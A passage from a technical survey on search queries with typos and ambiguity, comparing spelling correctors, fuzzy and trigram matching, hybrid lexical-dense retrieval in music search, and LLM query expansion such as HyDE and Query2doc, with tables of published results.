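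The fourth corrector uses word vectors, following an idea from a 2018 blog post by Ed Rushton. In the GloVe vectors, which come from a huge sample of web text, subtracting the vector for a misspelling from the vector for its correction gives roughly the same direction for many words. For example, adding the difference between "computer" and "compouter" to the vector for "extraordianry" gives a vector close to the one for "extraordinary". Rushton averaged this difference over many known misspellings. The corrector scales the average, adds it to the vector for each query word and looks up the nearest neighbour.

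| Corrector | Errors fixed, ANTIQUE (of 63) | Queries wrongly changed, ANTIQUE (of 200) | nDCG@10, ANTIQUE | nDCG@10, TREC 2019 | nDCG@10, TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Word vectors | 9 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48 | 42 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Hunspell | 14 | 52 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| pyspellchecker | 17 | 75 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

On average, no corrector improved on the uncorrected queries. The word-vector method scored slightly higher than them on TREC 2019, but the difference is too small to show in the table. On the same TREC 2019 queries, pyspellchecker lowered BM25's score by about 35%, although at least 40 of the 43 queries had nothing to correct. In Zhuang and Zuccon's experiment, putting a typo in every one of those queries lowered BM25's score by 48%.

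The word-vector method did no harm mainly because it made few changes. It treats any word without a GloVe vector as correct, and it can't repair missing spaces. It changed only one TREC query, replacing "ww1" with "war" but leaving the typo "volunterilay" in place. Its tiny gain on TREC 2019 comes from that change.

These results are better evidence that correction can harm retrieval than that it has no benefit. Zelch and colleagues also calculated the score for choosing the best output for each query, including the unchanged query, and it was at most 0.02 higher than the score without correction. The queries were so clean that even a perfect choice among these correctors could hardly have improved the results, so the experiment doesn't contradict the large gains on DL-typo, where every query has an error.

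#### Why rare words suffer

Overcorrection means changing a word that was spelled correctly. Dictionary tools do this because they treat unfamiliar words as errors and favour frequent replacements, as when they turned "wifi" into "wife". It tends to affect the words that matter most to BM25, because a rare word is likely to be missing from the dictionary and also has a high IDF. Changing that word removes the most useful term for finding relevant documents.

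The survey *Chinese Spelling Correction* (2025) reports that language models, which have no fixed dictionary, also frequently replace uncommon but correct expressions, including proper nouns, with more common ones. In one of its examples, a sentence about a graduation party contains a wrong character that sounds like the right one. The model kept that character and changed the one next to it, so the sentence now described a birthday party.

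Short queries make this worse because they offer little context. In *GUIDE*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested correction on a public set of Chinese queries and on searches from the video platform Kuaishou. They prompted a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with ten examples. Its precision, the share of its changes that were right, was 21% on the first set and 7% on the second.

Limiting the edits helps even without training. Simple-CSC used the same model but steered its output towards characters that sound or look like the original ones, which raised precision to 36% and 17%. Yang and colleagues trained a small model whose input records only how each character sounds or looks, so it learns to choose among characters that people confuse. Its precision was 44% and 68%. The 68% is partly due to training on Kuaishou's own queries, which the Qwen3 model was not trained on.

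### Misspelled questions in RAG

In a RAG system, a typo can harm both retrieval and generation, because the language model that writes the answer also reads the question. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in *QE-RAG* to measure the combined effect. They corrupted 20% or 40% of the questions in six question-answering datasets with common misspellings, keyboard slips and confusions between letters that look alike, in a ratio of 3:1:1. Each word in a corrupted question had a 30% chance of being selected, and each character in a selected word had a 30% chance of being corrupted.

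A damaged question can harm both the document search and the language model's reading of the question, and the first experiments separated these effects. The model's answers improved when it received the damaged question with documents found using the correct one, and also when it received the correct question with the poorly chosen documents. They improved most when it received both the correct question and the documents found with it.

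The main experiment used BGE, a BERT-sized dense retriever, which supplied three documents per question. F1 measures the overlap in words between the system's answer and the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. These are averages over the six datasets with Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) writing the answers:

| System | What needs typo or correction training | F1, no errors | F1, 20% damaged | F1, 40% damaged |
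|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | nothing | 39.3 | 35.7 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3 corrects the question first | nothing | 28.7 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Typo-trained retriever | retriever | 39.7 | 36.6 | 33.7 |
| Typo-trained retriever and trained corrector | retriever and corrector | 39.7 | 37.7 | 35.3 |

Damaging 40% of the questions lowered the average score by 7.1 points, so the damaged questions must have lost about 18 points each on average, nearly half their score. The trained retriever recovered about a quarter of the average loss at the 20% error rate and a fifth at 40%. Adding the trained corrector raised the share recovered to about half.

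Simply asking Llama 3 to correct each question lowered scores at every error rate, and by more than 10 points even on questions with no errors. Such a large drop suggests that the model often did something other than correct spelling, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues note that models tend to answer a question when they should correct it. Llama 3 was a small model from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how a current model would handle the same instruction.

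Their trained corrector first retrieves documents using the damaged question, then reads the question and documents together, which can reveal the spelling of an unfamiliar name. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples taught it to make only corrections. Answers to undamaged questions stayed almost exactly as good as before, so this modest amount of training seems to have fixed the overcorrection. The main comparison doesn't include this corrector with an ordinary retriever, the version that would interest someone who can't retrain.

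### Latency and cost

Correction delays every search, including the majority that need none. Garg, Tandon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries*, compared three kinds of corrector for Amazon's music service on 1,618 queries, of which 28.7% were already correct. SymSpell is an edit-distance tool that saves time by storing dictionary words with letters deleted in advance. Claude Haiku, a small commercial language model, worked from a prompt with information about the catalogue. Garg and colleagues trained the third, a six-layer network, on artificial and real misspellings. The first row follows from the make-up of the test set:

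| Corrector | Output exactly right | Correct queries left unchanged | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 100% | 0 |
| SymSpell | 22.2% | 65.1% | under 1 ms |
| Claude Haiku | 48.3% | 53.5% | about 800 ms |
| Small trained corrector | 41.1% | 88.4% | under 4 ms |

SymSpell again did worse than no correction. Haiku produced the most exact corrections but altered nearly half of the queries that were already correct, so overcorrection is not limited to GPT-3.5. Its mistakes were also larger, because it tended to expand a short query into a guess at the full name. The test counts these expansions as errors, but they might still find the right artist.

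Letting the model reason first makes correction slower still. In *Sandwich Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to correct Chinese queries with one wrong, missing or misplaced word. It took 1.1 to 2.0 seconds per query when it reasoned before answering, and 0.45 to 0.9 seconds when it gave the correction first and stopped there, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their own method trains the model so that its immediate correction agrees with the one it would reach after reasoning. This was slightly more accurate than both alternatives, but they acknowledge that it was still too slow for some search engines, at about 0.47 seconds for short queries.

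The price of correcting queries with a language model is less of an obstacle than the time it takes. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) lists gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. At those prices, correcting a thousand queries costs about 1.4 cents if each uses 100 input tokens and 20 output tokens. A model that reasons first costs more because it writes many more tokens.

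Elaborate pipelines cost far more. *RECOVER* (2026) corrects names in speech transcripts, using one language-model role to propose changes and another to check them. It cost $0.84 per thousand segments with GPT-4o-mini and $13.57 with GPT-4o, and took around six seconds per segment with either. Transcript segments are usually longer than typed queries, so these figures are closer to an upper limit for queries.

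#### A deployed example

chATLAS answers questions about the internal documents of ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at CERN with about 6,000 members. In its assistant mode, a small language model, gpt-5-nano, first corrects the spelling of each query. It also replaces references to earlier messages, so that a follow-up such as "how do I run it?" names the program in question. The system then searches with the rewritten query. Its plain search mode, which returns a list of documents without a written answer, skips this step.

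That division is sensible, since someone waiting for a generated answer will hardly notice a short extra delay. Egan and colleagues kept the rewriting conservative and left a more aggressive option off by default. They did not measure the correction step separately, so its benefit is unknown. Overcorrection is worth checking for here, because ATLAS documents are full of acronyms and ordinary words with special meanings.

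### When to leave the query alone

Whether to correct every query comes down to a simple comparison. Let p be the share of queries with a typo, G the average gain from correction on those queries, and H the average harm to the rest. Correction pays if

p × G > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (G + H)

For pyspellchecker with plain BERT on MS MARCO, G is 0.095 and H is 0.049, so correction improves results overall only if more than 34% of queries contain a typo. On DL-typo the threshold is about 10%, but that figure is based on only 60 queries. For Bing on MS MARCO the threshold is below 1%. The corpus that supplied the DL-typo queries had errors in about 9,200 of 55,000 queries, or 17%. Zelch and colleagues cite a 2017 test on that corpus in which only Google's corrector got more queries right than leaving every query unchanged.

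Correction is less worthwhile with a retriever that already handles typos well, such as several of the LLM-based models that Li and colleagues tested. If a typo lowers the retriever's score by 10% and one query in six has a typo, perfect correction would raise the average score by less than 2% of its clean level. A corrector that lowered the score on correctly spelled queries by more than 2% would cancel that gain.

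Correcting only the queries that need it would be better, but those queries are hard to identify. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) tested dense retrievers on queries freely rewritten by a language model, which goes further than spelling correction. Rewriting lowered nDCG@10 by 9.0% on a dataset whose queries already suited the documents and raised it by 5.1% on one whose queries used non-standard terms. A simple classifier that chose when to rewrite avoided the worst losses but did not reliably beat never rewriting. Simpler rewriting also did better in a live test on a shopping site. *PRECISE* (2026) reports that basic translation and error correction raised click-through by 5.7%, while a more elaborate rewrite raised it by 4.3% and reduced clicks on queries mixing Hindi and English.

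Some queries can bypass the corrector by rule. Garg and colleagues keep a list of popular queries with verified corrections, which overrides their model. A system can also check words against its own collection instead of a general dictionary, so that it leaves "wifi" unchanged if many documents contain it. Requiring a minimum number of documents would prevent a typo like "paryt" on one page from counting as a word. Product codes and text in quotation marks are also worth exempting, since users who type them usually want an exact match.

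When a correction is uncertain, the system can search for both the original and the corrected query and merge the results, though this requires a second search. Searching for both also suits words with more than one accepted spelling. Sperduti and Moreo point out that neither "labor" nor "labour" is the single standard form, so replacing one with the other could make BM25 miss relevant documents.

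## Misspelled artist and song names in music search

Artist and song names often contain deliberate misspellings. A spell-checker that changes "weeknd" to "weekend" steers listeners away from the singer The Weeknd, while one that accepts "weekend" as a valid word fails listeners who wanted the singer. *Striking the Right Chord* (Sharma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes more cases from Amazon Music. "Pink" may need to become "p!nk". "Christoph" could mean the artist Christophe or Christopher, and a one-word query gives no context to decide between them. In a large share of searches for "Gaddiyan Uchhiya Rakhiya", a viral hit in India, the spelling was more than two edits away from the title.

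Most names are also rare. On Apple Music, rare queries make up 83% of all distinct queries and about 30% of search sessions, according to *Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for Apple Music Search*. When a rare-query session goes badly, it is usually because the search never found the right item, so better ranking would not have helped. The catalogue also grows by hundreds of thousands of tracks a day, so any list of known names is soon out of date.

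### Dense retrievers and rare names

Dense retrievers used to do badly on rare names even when the user spelled them correctly. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, built a test called EntityQuestions from 24 kinds of fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. A typical question is "Where was Arve Furset born?" They compared BM25 with a retriever that follows Karpukhin and colleagues' design and had learned from Natural Questions. The scores give the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages:

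| Questions | Dense retriever | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| What is the capital of …? | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| Where was … born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| Who is …'s child? | 19.2% | 85.0% |

Training on four question sets instead of one raised the dense retriever's average only to 56.7%. To see whether rarity was the problem, the researchers sorted the entities by how many Wikipedia links point to them. The dense retriever did well on the most common entities but got worse quickly as they became rarer. BM25 was less sensitive to rarity because it can match a new name as long as the spelling is the same.

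A further experiment suggests that the encoder can represent rare names but hadn't learned to use them. Sciavolino and colleagues fine-tuned the retriever on up to 8,000 birthplace questions that shared no name tokens with the test questions. Accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%. Tuning only the passage encoder gave 72.8%, and tuning only the question encoder gave 45.4%. Before tuning, the passages that answer birthplace questions were close together in the vector space, so the retriever could hardly distinguish one person's biography from another's.

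The improvement from the birthplace training did not carry over to other questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%, and the EntityQuestions average was still only 56.2%.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that dense retrievers, including Contriever, favour documents that use the query's exact form of a name over documents that use a variant, such as "Gomez" for "Gomes".

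#### What newer models have changed

Newer dense retrievers beat BM25 at finding entities in general. On DBPedia, a BEIR dataset of 400 short queries about entities, Li and colleagues measured an nDCG@10 of 0.310 for BM25 and 0.499 to 0.524 for Qwen3, Linq and GTE. But those entities were not chosen for being rare, so the result doesn't show whether dense retrievers also beat BM25 on rare ones.

Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026), in *Think Before You Link*, come closer to a test of rare names. Their system uses a text in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese and its accompanying image to find the English Wikipedia article for a marked name. An 8-billion-parameter model that reasons and searches was right 87.9% of the time with dense search, 85.8% with BM25 and 84.2% with no search. The researchers point out that BM25 cannot match a name in another script to an English title. That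 can't fully explain dense search's advantage, because Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet. Dense search still beat BM25 by 2.6 points there, more than in Japanese or Tamil. Accuracy was lower for rare names, at 63.9% for the 5% of entities with articles in the fewest languages. Failed retrieval accounted for 72% of the system's remaining errors.

In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for entities that a retriever almost never returns. They put a random Wikipedia entity among 800 candidates, used the opening paragraph of a related entity as the query, and checked whether the target ranked in the top 50. It did about 11% of the time with Contriever, compared with 6% by chance. ReasonIR did much better but also seldom found some entities. The test measures association more than name lookup, since a query about Romanesque architecture is supposed to retrieve a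 particular St Martin's Church without naming it.

Their remedy does not change the retriever. A small trained model predicts from an entity's vector how hard the entity will be to find. The system then indexes extra versions of the documents that mention the hard-to-find entities, with background text from Wikipedia added. This raised nDCG@10 by an average of 0.045 across eight retrievers and three benchmarks.

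### Matching that tolerates errors

Fuzzy matching accepts a name that is close to the query and does not require an exact match. One way to do this is to calculate the edit distance between the query and every name in the index, then return the nearest. Many spell-checkers use the same measure, but here the candidates come from the collection itself, so the search can never "correct" an artist's name to an ordinary word that no title contains.

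Medicine searches give an idea of how often people need fuzzy matching, since drug names, like artist names, are rare words that many users have only heard. *Nationwide analysis of medicine search behaviour and system performance* (Athauda-Arachchi, Athauda-Arachchi and Fernandopulle, 2026) covers 1,497,304 queries to MediVerify, Sri Lanka's public search engine for approved medicines. About 85% matched a registered name exactly. The other 15%, some 225,000 queries, needed fuzzy matching because of misspellings or partial names. About 10% of all queries were one edit away from a name, 3% were two away, and 2% were three or more. MediVerify uses Levenshtein distance, which counts two swapped letters as two edits, so some of the queries in that 3% probably contain a single typing mistake.

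MediVerify accepts up to five edits, which is very loose for short names because five replacements can turn any five-letter word into any other. The system reduces this problem by listing the nearest names first. About 99% of queries returned something, but not necessarily the right medicine.

Comparing a query with every name is manageable for MediVerify's 11,933 products, but a music service has millions of names to check. Half of MediVerify's searches took 8 milliseconds or less, though the slowest 1% took about 800 milliseconds or more, and queries with more errors tended to be slower.

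#### Character n-grams

An ordinary inverted index can match misspelled names if it is built on character n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring characters. The usual length is three, called a trigram. The index lists the names that contain each trigram, so a misspelled name can still match on the trigrams that the error left intact.

"Taylor" contains the trigrams tay, ayl, ylo and lor. "Tayler" contains tay, ayl, yle and ler. Two of the four survive the typo, which is enough to bring "taylor" up as a candidate. A common way to score the match is to divide the number of shared trigrams by the number of different trigrams in the two words together, here 2/6. For the query "tayler", some possible matches compare as follows:

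| Word in the index | Trigrams | Shared with "tayler" | Overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taylor | tay, ayl, ylo, lor | tay, ayl | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1 |
| tyler | tyl, yle, ler | yle, ler | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1 |
| baylor | bay, ayl, ylo, lor | ayl | 1/7 = 0.14 | 2 |
| butler | but, utl, tle, ler | ler | 1/7 = 0.14 | 3 |

For the query "tayler", trigram matching ranks "tyler" above "taylor" because "tyler" is shorter and has fewer trigrams that fail to match. Edit distance can't separate them either, since each is one edit away. A second word usually resolves the ambiguity. For example, "tayler swift" shares five trigrams with "taylor swift" but only two with "tyler".

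The number of trigrams that still match depends on where the error falls. A wrong letter near the end of "taylor" breaks two trigrams, but one in the middle breaks three, so "tailor" keeps only "lor". Short names are affected most. "P!nk" and "pink" differ by one character and have no trigram in common, and a two-letter word has no trigrams at all. Matching on character pairs instead would connect "p!nk" with "pink" through "nk", but also with "funk" and "bank".

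One advantage of trigrams over edit distance on whole queries is that they don't depend on word order if the index takes them from each word separately. The queries "sabrina carpenter" and "carpenter sabrina" then have the same trigrams, but turning one into the other takes many edits.

### Amazon Music's learned sparse retriever

Amazon Music relied on trigrams to connect new misspellings with queries it already knew. Greyson, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Surface-Form Neural Sparse Retrieval*, built a learned sparse retriever for the same job. It works inside a larger system that remembers which song or artist people played after each past query. For a new query Q, the system scores an entity E by adding up over the past queries Q′:

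score(Q, E) ≈ Σ P(Q′ | Q) × P(E | Q′)

Each past query contributes its similarity to the new query multiplied by how often it led to the entity. If "tayler swift" has a similarity of 0.8 to "taylor swift", and 90% of the people who typed "taylor swift" played the singer, that past query contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Once somebody plays the singer after typing "tayler swift", the system stores that spelling too, so the next person who types it gets an exact match.

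The retriever supplies the similarity. Its "documents" are therefore past queries, and it handles them in three steps:

1. A tokenizer that learned from 20 million music queries splits text into pieces of at most three characters. A typo then tends to change only one or two small pieces.
2. Ahead of time, a BERT-sized encoder reads each past query and gives weights to pieces in its vocabulary, including pieces the query doesn't contain. The stored query "taylor swift" can thus get some weight on "ler".
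3. At search time, the system splits the new query into pieces and looks them up in an inverted index. The score is the sum, over the query's pieces, of the piece's IDF times its stored weight. No neural network runs at this point.

Greyson and colleagues trained the model only on surface form, meaning how a name looks rather than what it means. They paired two past queries only if both had led to the same entity, their lengths were similar, and the edit distance was small. The limit was one edit for queries shorter than 20 characters, and one more for each further ten characters. "Taylor swift" and "tayler swift" qualify, but two different descriptions of the same song do not. They wanted to stop the model from learning synonyms and returning loosely related results.

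They tested it on an index of 6 million past queries, with 237,000 test queries in eight languages:

| Method | Recall@10 | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|
| Plain trigrams | 52.1% | 2,634 |
| Amazon's production trigrams | 57.7% | 2,299 |
| General-purpose learned sparse retriever | 79.5% | 2,152 |
| Edit distance | 83.4% | 1,465 |
| Amazon's learned sparse retriever | 91.4% | 2,471 |

For someone who can't train a model, the edit-distance result is the most useful one in the table. Edit distance closes about three quarters of the gap between the production trigrams and the new retriever, but handles roughly a third fewer queries per second. It also beats the general-purpose learned sparse retriever, which had no training on music. The test may overstate how well edit distance works, however, because the test queries apparently come from the same pairs with small edit distances that supplied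 the training data.

Most of the improvement comes from training on pairs of spellings rather than from the short word pieces. When Greyson and colleagues gave the same retrieval training to a general multilingual BERT, which uses ordinary word pieces, its recall@10 was 90.6% to 93.7%, depending on how many terms each document could keep. On a smaller collection, replacing the three-character pieces with WordPiece lowered recall from 94.9% to 90.9%. The method requires this training, which took about 16 hours on eight GPUs, so a team that needs a defence without retraining can't use it.

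The benefit to listeners is also much smaller than the jump from 57.7% to 91.4%. The researchers replayed about 750,000 logged queries through a simulation of the full system. With ordinary text matching alone, 88.8% of the items people had clicked were in the top 25. Adding the memory of past queries with trigram matching raised this to 95.5%, and replacing the trigrams with the new retriever raised it to 96.3%. Text matching and exact matches with past queries already handle most searches, so fuzzy matching has little to add.

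### Apple Music's hybrid

Apple kept its existing word index and added a dense retriever beside it. It fine-tuned the retriever's 305-million-parameter encoder from a small multilingual GTE model, using its own search logs. The rankers that reorder the results afterwards did not need training.

Each item's text includes its title, artist, genre and some lyrics, along with unusual queries that have led people to it. For Bob Dylan, these queries include "bib dillan" and "robert allen zimmerman", the singer's birth name. A lexical index could also include such queries, without any neural model, but this only works for items that people have already found.

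#### Putting two kinds of score on one scale

The hard part of a hybrid is that the two scores mean different things. A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, while Apple's text-match score has its own range, and years of hand-tuned rules depend on it. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the ranks, but Apple's rankers expected a score. The system therefore computes

blended score = text score + β × cosine similarity

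and chooses β with the help of known misspellings. Suppose an item has a text score of 50 for the correctly spelled query and 30 for the misspelled one, and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the latter. With β = 25, the dense part adds 20 and makes up exactly for the typo. Apple fitted β over many such pairs. Choosing it by ranking quality had not worked well, because a wide range of values gave nearly the same nDCG.

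The blended scores are still too high, since the correctly spelled query also gains about 20 points and reaches 70. Apple corrects this by matching their distribution to that of the old text scores. If 90% of blended scores are below 70 and 90% of the old text scores were below 50, the system replaces 70 with 50. It does the same at other percentiles and interpolates between them. This preserves the order of the blended results and gives the rankers scores in the range they were designed for.

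#### Offline and live results

Fine-tuning the encoder raised the share of test queries with the right item in the top ten from 39% to 66%. On misspelled queries from the logs, the share rose from 42% to 79%. Compared with Apple's existing search engine, the full hybrid improved a graded measure of result quality by only 0.5% on a sample of real queries.

Apple then ran an 18-day test on listeners worldwide. The hybrid increased conversion, the share of sessions in which people played, saved or shared something, by 2.28%. Most of the increase came from rare queries:

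| Queries | Share of different queries | Share of sessions | Change in conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.6% | 39.8% | +0.14% |
| Medium | 16.7% | 29.9% | +0.89% |
| Rare | 82.8% | 30.2% | +7.93% |

Searches with no results fell by 86%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a dense retriever can always return a nearest neighbour, however distant. The rise in conversion is better evidence that the extra results were useful.

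A second version of the hybrid, tested at the same time, admitted a dense result only if its text-match score was high enough. Conversion rose by only 0.81%, and empty searches fell by 7%. The rule rejected items that the word index could not find, which were the reason for adding dense search. This is a risk in any hybrid that uses one retriever to check the other. The successful version instead capped the number of dense results.

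### When the two searches cover for each other

If a lexical and a dense retriever each miss 20 queries in 100 and their misses are unrelated, both will fail on only about 4, and merging their result lists will cover the other 96 or so. Merging doesn't help if they miss the same 20.

In one of Apple's examples, the word index found nothing for "gnarly by cat's eye", but the dense retriever connected it with "Gnarly" by the group KATSEYE. BM25 is better suited to rare titles typed correctly, because it only needs the spelling to match, while a dense retriever may confuse the title with similar ones.

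Adding a neural retriever to BM25 can help only slightly when names are spelled correctly. *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation* (2022) used a language model to rerank the top 1,000 results for EntityQuestions. After reranking, the answer was in the top 20 for 79.3% of questions when the candidates came from BM25, 76.0% when they came from Contriever, a neural retriever, and 80.2% when they came from both.

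Names with errors or in different languages leave more room. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, describes a program, EnsembleLink, that matches records from two databases without any task-specific training. It takes the top 30 candidates from a dense retriever and the top 30 from a character n-gram search, which first converts other scripts to Latin letters, and then scores the combined list. N-grams easily connect "Montegomery" with "Montgomery" but cannot connect "OKC" with "Oklahoma City", which a dense retriever can. These are the shares of names for which each method put the right record first:

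| Names | Character n-grams | Dense retriever | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina voters | 96.5% | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| People and organisations, six languages to English | 29.4% | 67.4% | 73.6% |
| Places, six languages to English | 49.6% | 73.1% | 81.2% |

Part of the full combination's lead comes from its rerankers, but a separate comparison isolates the search. For people and organisations, the two lists of 30 contained the right record 92.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a single dense list of 60. For places, the figures were 95.0% and 93.8%. The n-gram search brought no benefit on longer texts, such as summaries of bills, so it is worth adding mainly for short names, where it adds little overhead.

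#### When both fail

Both searches fail when the query and the right item share neither letters nor context. Nearly all the places that EnsembleLink failed to retrieve were names given without a country or region. No method Dasanaike tested reliably matched acronyms to full names.

The typical case in music search is a badly misspelled rare name, and typos in rare words hurt both lexical and dense retrievers. Also searching a trigram index is a reasonable defence if the misspelling keeps a few of the name's three-letter sequences. It won't help much with names as short as "p!nk".

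Apple's hybrid raised conversion by up to 6.7% in some countries but by only 1.4% in Japan, 0.6% in China and 0.5% in South Korea. The developers attribute the smaller gains to the writing systems, the lack of clear word boundaries and differing ways of transliterating names.

After finding the right name, a search system must also rank it first. In EnsembleLink's tests on people and organisations, the right record was missing from the candidates for 1,417 of 18,000 queries. For another 3,327, it was among the candidates but ranked below a wrong record. A music search for "Christoph" would have the same ranking problem. A good hybrid retriever can find both Christophe and Christopher, but the query gives no basis for putting either first.

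## Expanding ambiguous and unfamiliar queries with a language model

A language model can expand a short or vague query by adding text to it before the search. On ordinary web questions, this can raise BM25's nDCG@10 by more than a third. However, *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka et al., 2025) found that expansion helps less when the model can't answer the question itself, and that it can narrow the results when a query has several meanings. With dense retrievers, expansion often made the results worse.

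### One query with two meanings

The query "jaguar speed" could refer to the animal or the car. BM25 can't distinguish them because both are the same string. A page of average length that contains each query word once gets the same score whichever jaguar it describes. The meaning with more pages therefore tends to take up more of the top results. If 90 car pages and 10 cat pages tie, ten picked at random will include nine car pages and one cat page on average.

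A dense retriever uses context, but "speed" does little to distinguish the car from the cat, and the retriever must represent the query as a single point. Suppose an encoder with two-entry vectors puts car pages at (1, 0) and cat pages at (0, 1). A query halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), has a similarity of 0.71 to both. A page that lists everything called "Jaguar" may be closer to that point than any page that gives a speed. If the training pairs were mostly about cars, the query may land at (0.95, 0.31) instead, which ranks every car page above every cat page.

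Ambiguous questions remain a problem in RAG systems even when more text is retrieved. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that the stronger language models it tested were right about 10 to 15 percentage points less often on ambiguous questions than on unambiguous ones. Retrieved text improved the answers to both kinds but widened the gap. The best models using retrieved text exceeded 70% on unambiguous questions but reached only 60% on ambiguous ones.

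### Expanding from the first results

The classic way to expand a query is pseudo-relevance feedback. The system searches once, assumes the top results are relevant, adds words typical of them to the query and searches again. If nine of the first ten results for "jaguar speed" are about cars, the system will add words like "engine" and "horsepower", and the second search will find even fewer pages about the cat.

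The method therefore works best when the first search already returns relevant results. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) tested RM3, a standard version of the method, with BM25. RM3 raised nDCG@10 from 0.506 to 0.522 on the TREC 2019 queries but lowered it from 0.285 to 0.251 on DL-HARD, a set of 50 difficult queries. Feedback can also harm dense retrieval. In *LLM-QE* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), it lowered Contriever's score on Natural Questions (NQ) from 0.254 to 0.210.

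### HyDE and Query2doc

Language models can suggest words without a first search. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings. It works in four steps:

1. A language model receives the query and an instruction such as "write a paragraph that answers the question".
2. It writes N different passages, which may contain false details.
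3. The retriever's document encoder f turns each passage dᵢ into a vector and averages these vectors with the vector of the query q:

   v = [ f(q) + Σ f(dᵢ) ] / (N + 1)

4. The system returns the real documents whose vectors are most similar to v.

HyDE searches with an invented answer, on the idea that it resembles a real answer more than a question does. Gao and colleagues expected the encoder to lose many of the false details when it compresses a passage into one vector. On the TREC 2019 queries, HyDE raised nDCG@10 from 0.445 to 0.613 with the original Contriever, which had no training on queries with known answers. With a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, the gain was smaller, from 0.621 to 0.674. When a weaker language model wrote the answers for this version, the score fell to 0.602, below the score without HyDE.

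HyDE's averaging suits queries with one meaning, and Gao and colleagues explicitly assume that the query is unambiguous. If the model writes five passages for "jaguar speed", all about the car, averaging them with the query vector, which lies halfway between the car and cat pages, gives (0.95, 0.12). This is much further from the cat pages than the original query was. If three passages are about the car and two are about the cat, the average is (0.62, 0.45), which is again between the two groups but closer to the car pages.

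Wang, Yang and Wei (2023), in *Query2doc*, kept the query and appended a passage to it. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model receives the instruction "Write a passage that answers the given query:", four examples and the new query.
2. It writes one passage of at most 128 tokens.
3. For BM25, the system repeats the query five times and adds the passage. For a dense retriever, it joins one copy of the query to the passage and encodes them together.

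Repeating the query stops the passage from outweighing it, because "jaguar" counts at least five times, while a word that occurs once in the passage counts once. This method raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 0.512 to 0.662 on the TREC 2019 queries. Searching with the passage alone gave 0.487, worse than the original query.

Wang and colleagues also improved several dense retrievers, but they trained those retrievers on expanded queries. Their results therefore don't show how adding passages to queries affects a retriever that isn't retrained.

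Both methods can address vocabulary mismatch without retraining because the language model has already learned which words tend to appear in an answer. For the query "who killed nicholas ii of russia", Query2doc's passage and the relevant document both mentioned the Bolsheviks and the tsar's five children.

An invented passage can supply a name missing from the query. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a question that mentions the silent film *The Soul of Buddha* but not the borough where it was shot. HyDE's passage correctly named Fort Lee, New Jersey, and nDCG@10 rose from 0.22 to 0.61. Naming the wrong borough would have led the search to the wrong pages.

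Expansion also slows search. In 2023, Query2doc's language model took more than two seconds per query, and the longer query increased BM25's search time from 16 to 177 milliseconds.

### When the model doesn't know the answer

Abe and colleagues tested whether expansion depends on what the language model knows. They asked the model to answer each query and compared its reply with the correct answer. For NQ and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the reply had to match exactly to count as known. For MS MARCO and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with longer answers, GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies, and partly correct ones also counted.

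The experiments used BM25, Contriever and E5-base, another BERT-sized dense retriever. GPT-3.5 Turbo or an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model expanded the queries in one of three ways. With Query2doc, the model wrote a passage, this time without examples. With the method from *Query Expansion by Prompting Large Language Models* (2023), it listed related keywords. With GaQR, it reworded the question without trying to answer it.

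The table gives the change in nDCG@10 when Llama 3 wrote passages for Query2doc. "Unfamiliar" queries are those it failed to answer:

| Dataset | BM25, unfamiliar | BM25, familiar | Contriever, unfamiliar | Contriever, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | +0.074 | +0.094 | −0.023 | +0.025 |
| TriviaQA | +0.032 | +0.039 | −0.019 | +0.003 |
| MS MARCO | −0.011 | +0.040 | −0.141 | −0.082 |
| BioASQ | +0.016 | +0.011 | −0.100 | −0.019 |

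Expansion did worse on unfamiliar queries in every comparison except BM25 on BioASQ, or seven of the eight. The same pattern held with GPT-3.5 on MS MARCO, where Query2doc raised BM25's score by 0.052 on familiar queries and lowered it by 0.006 on unfamiliar ones.

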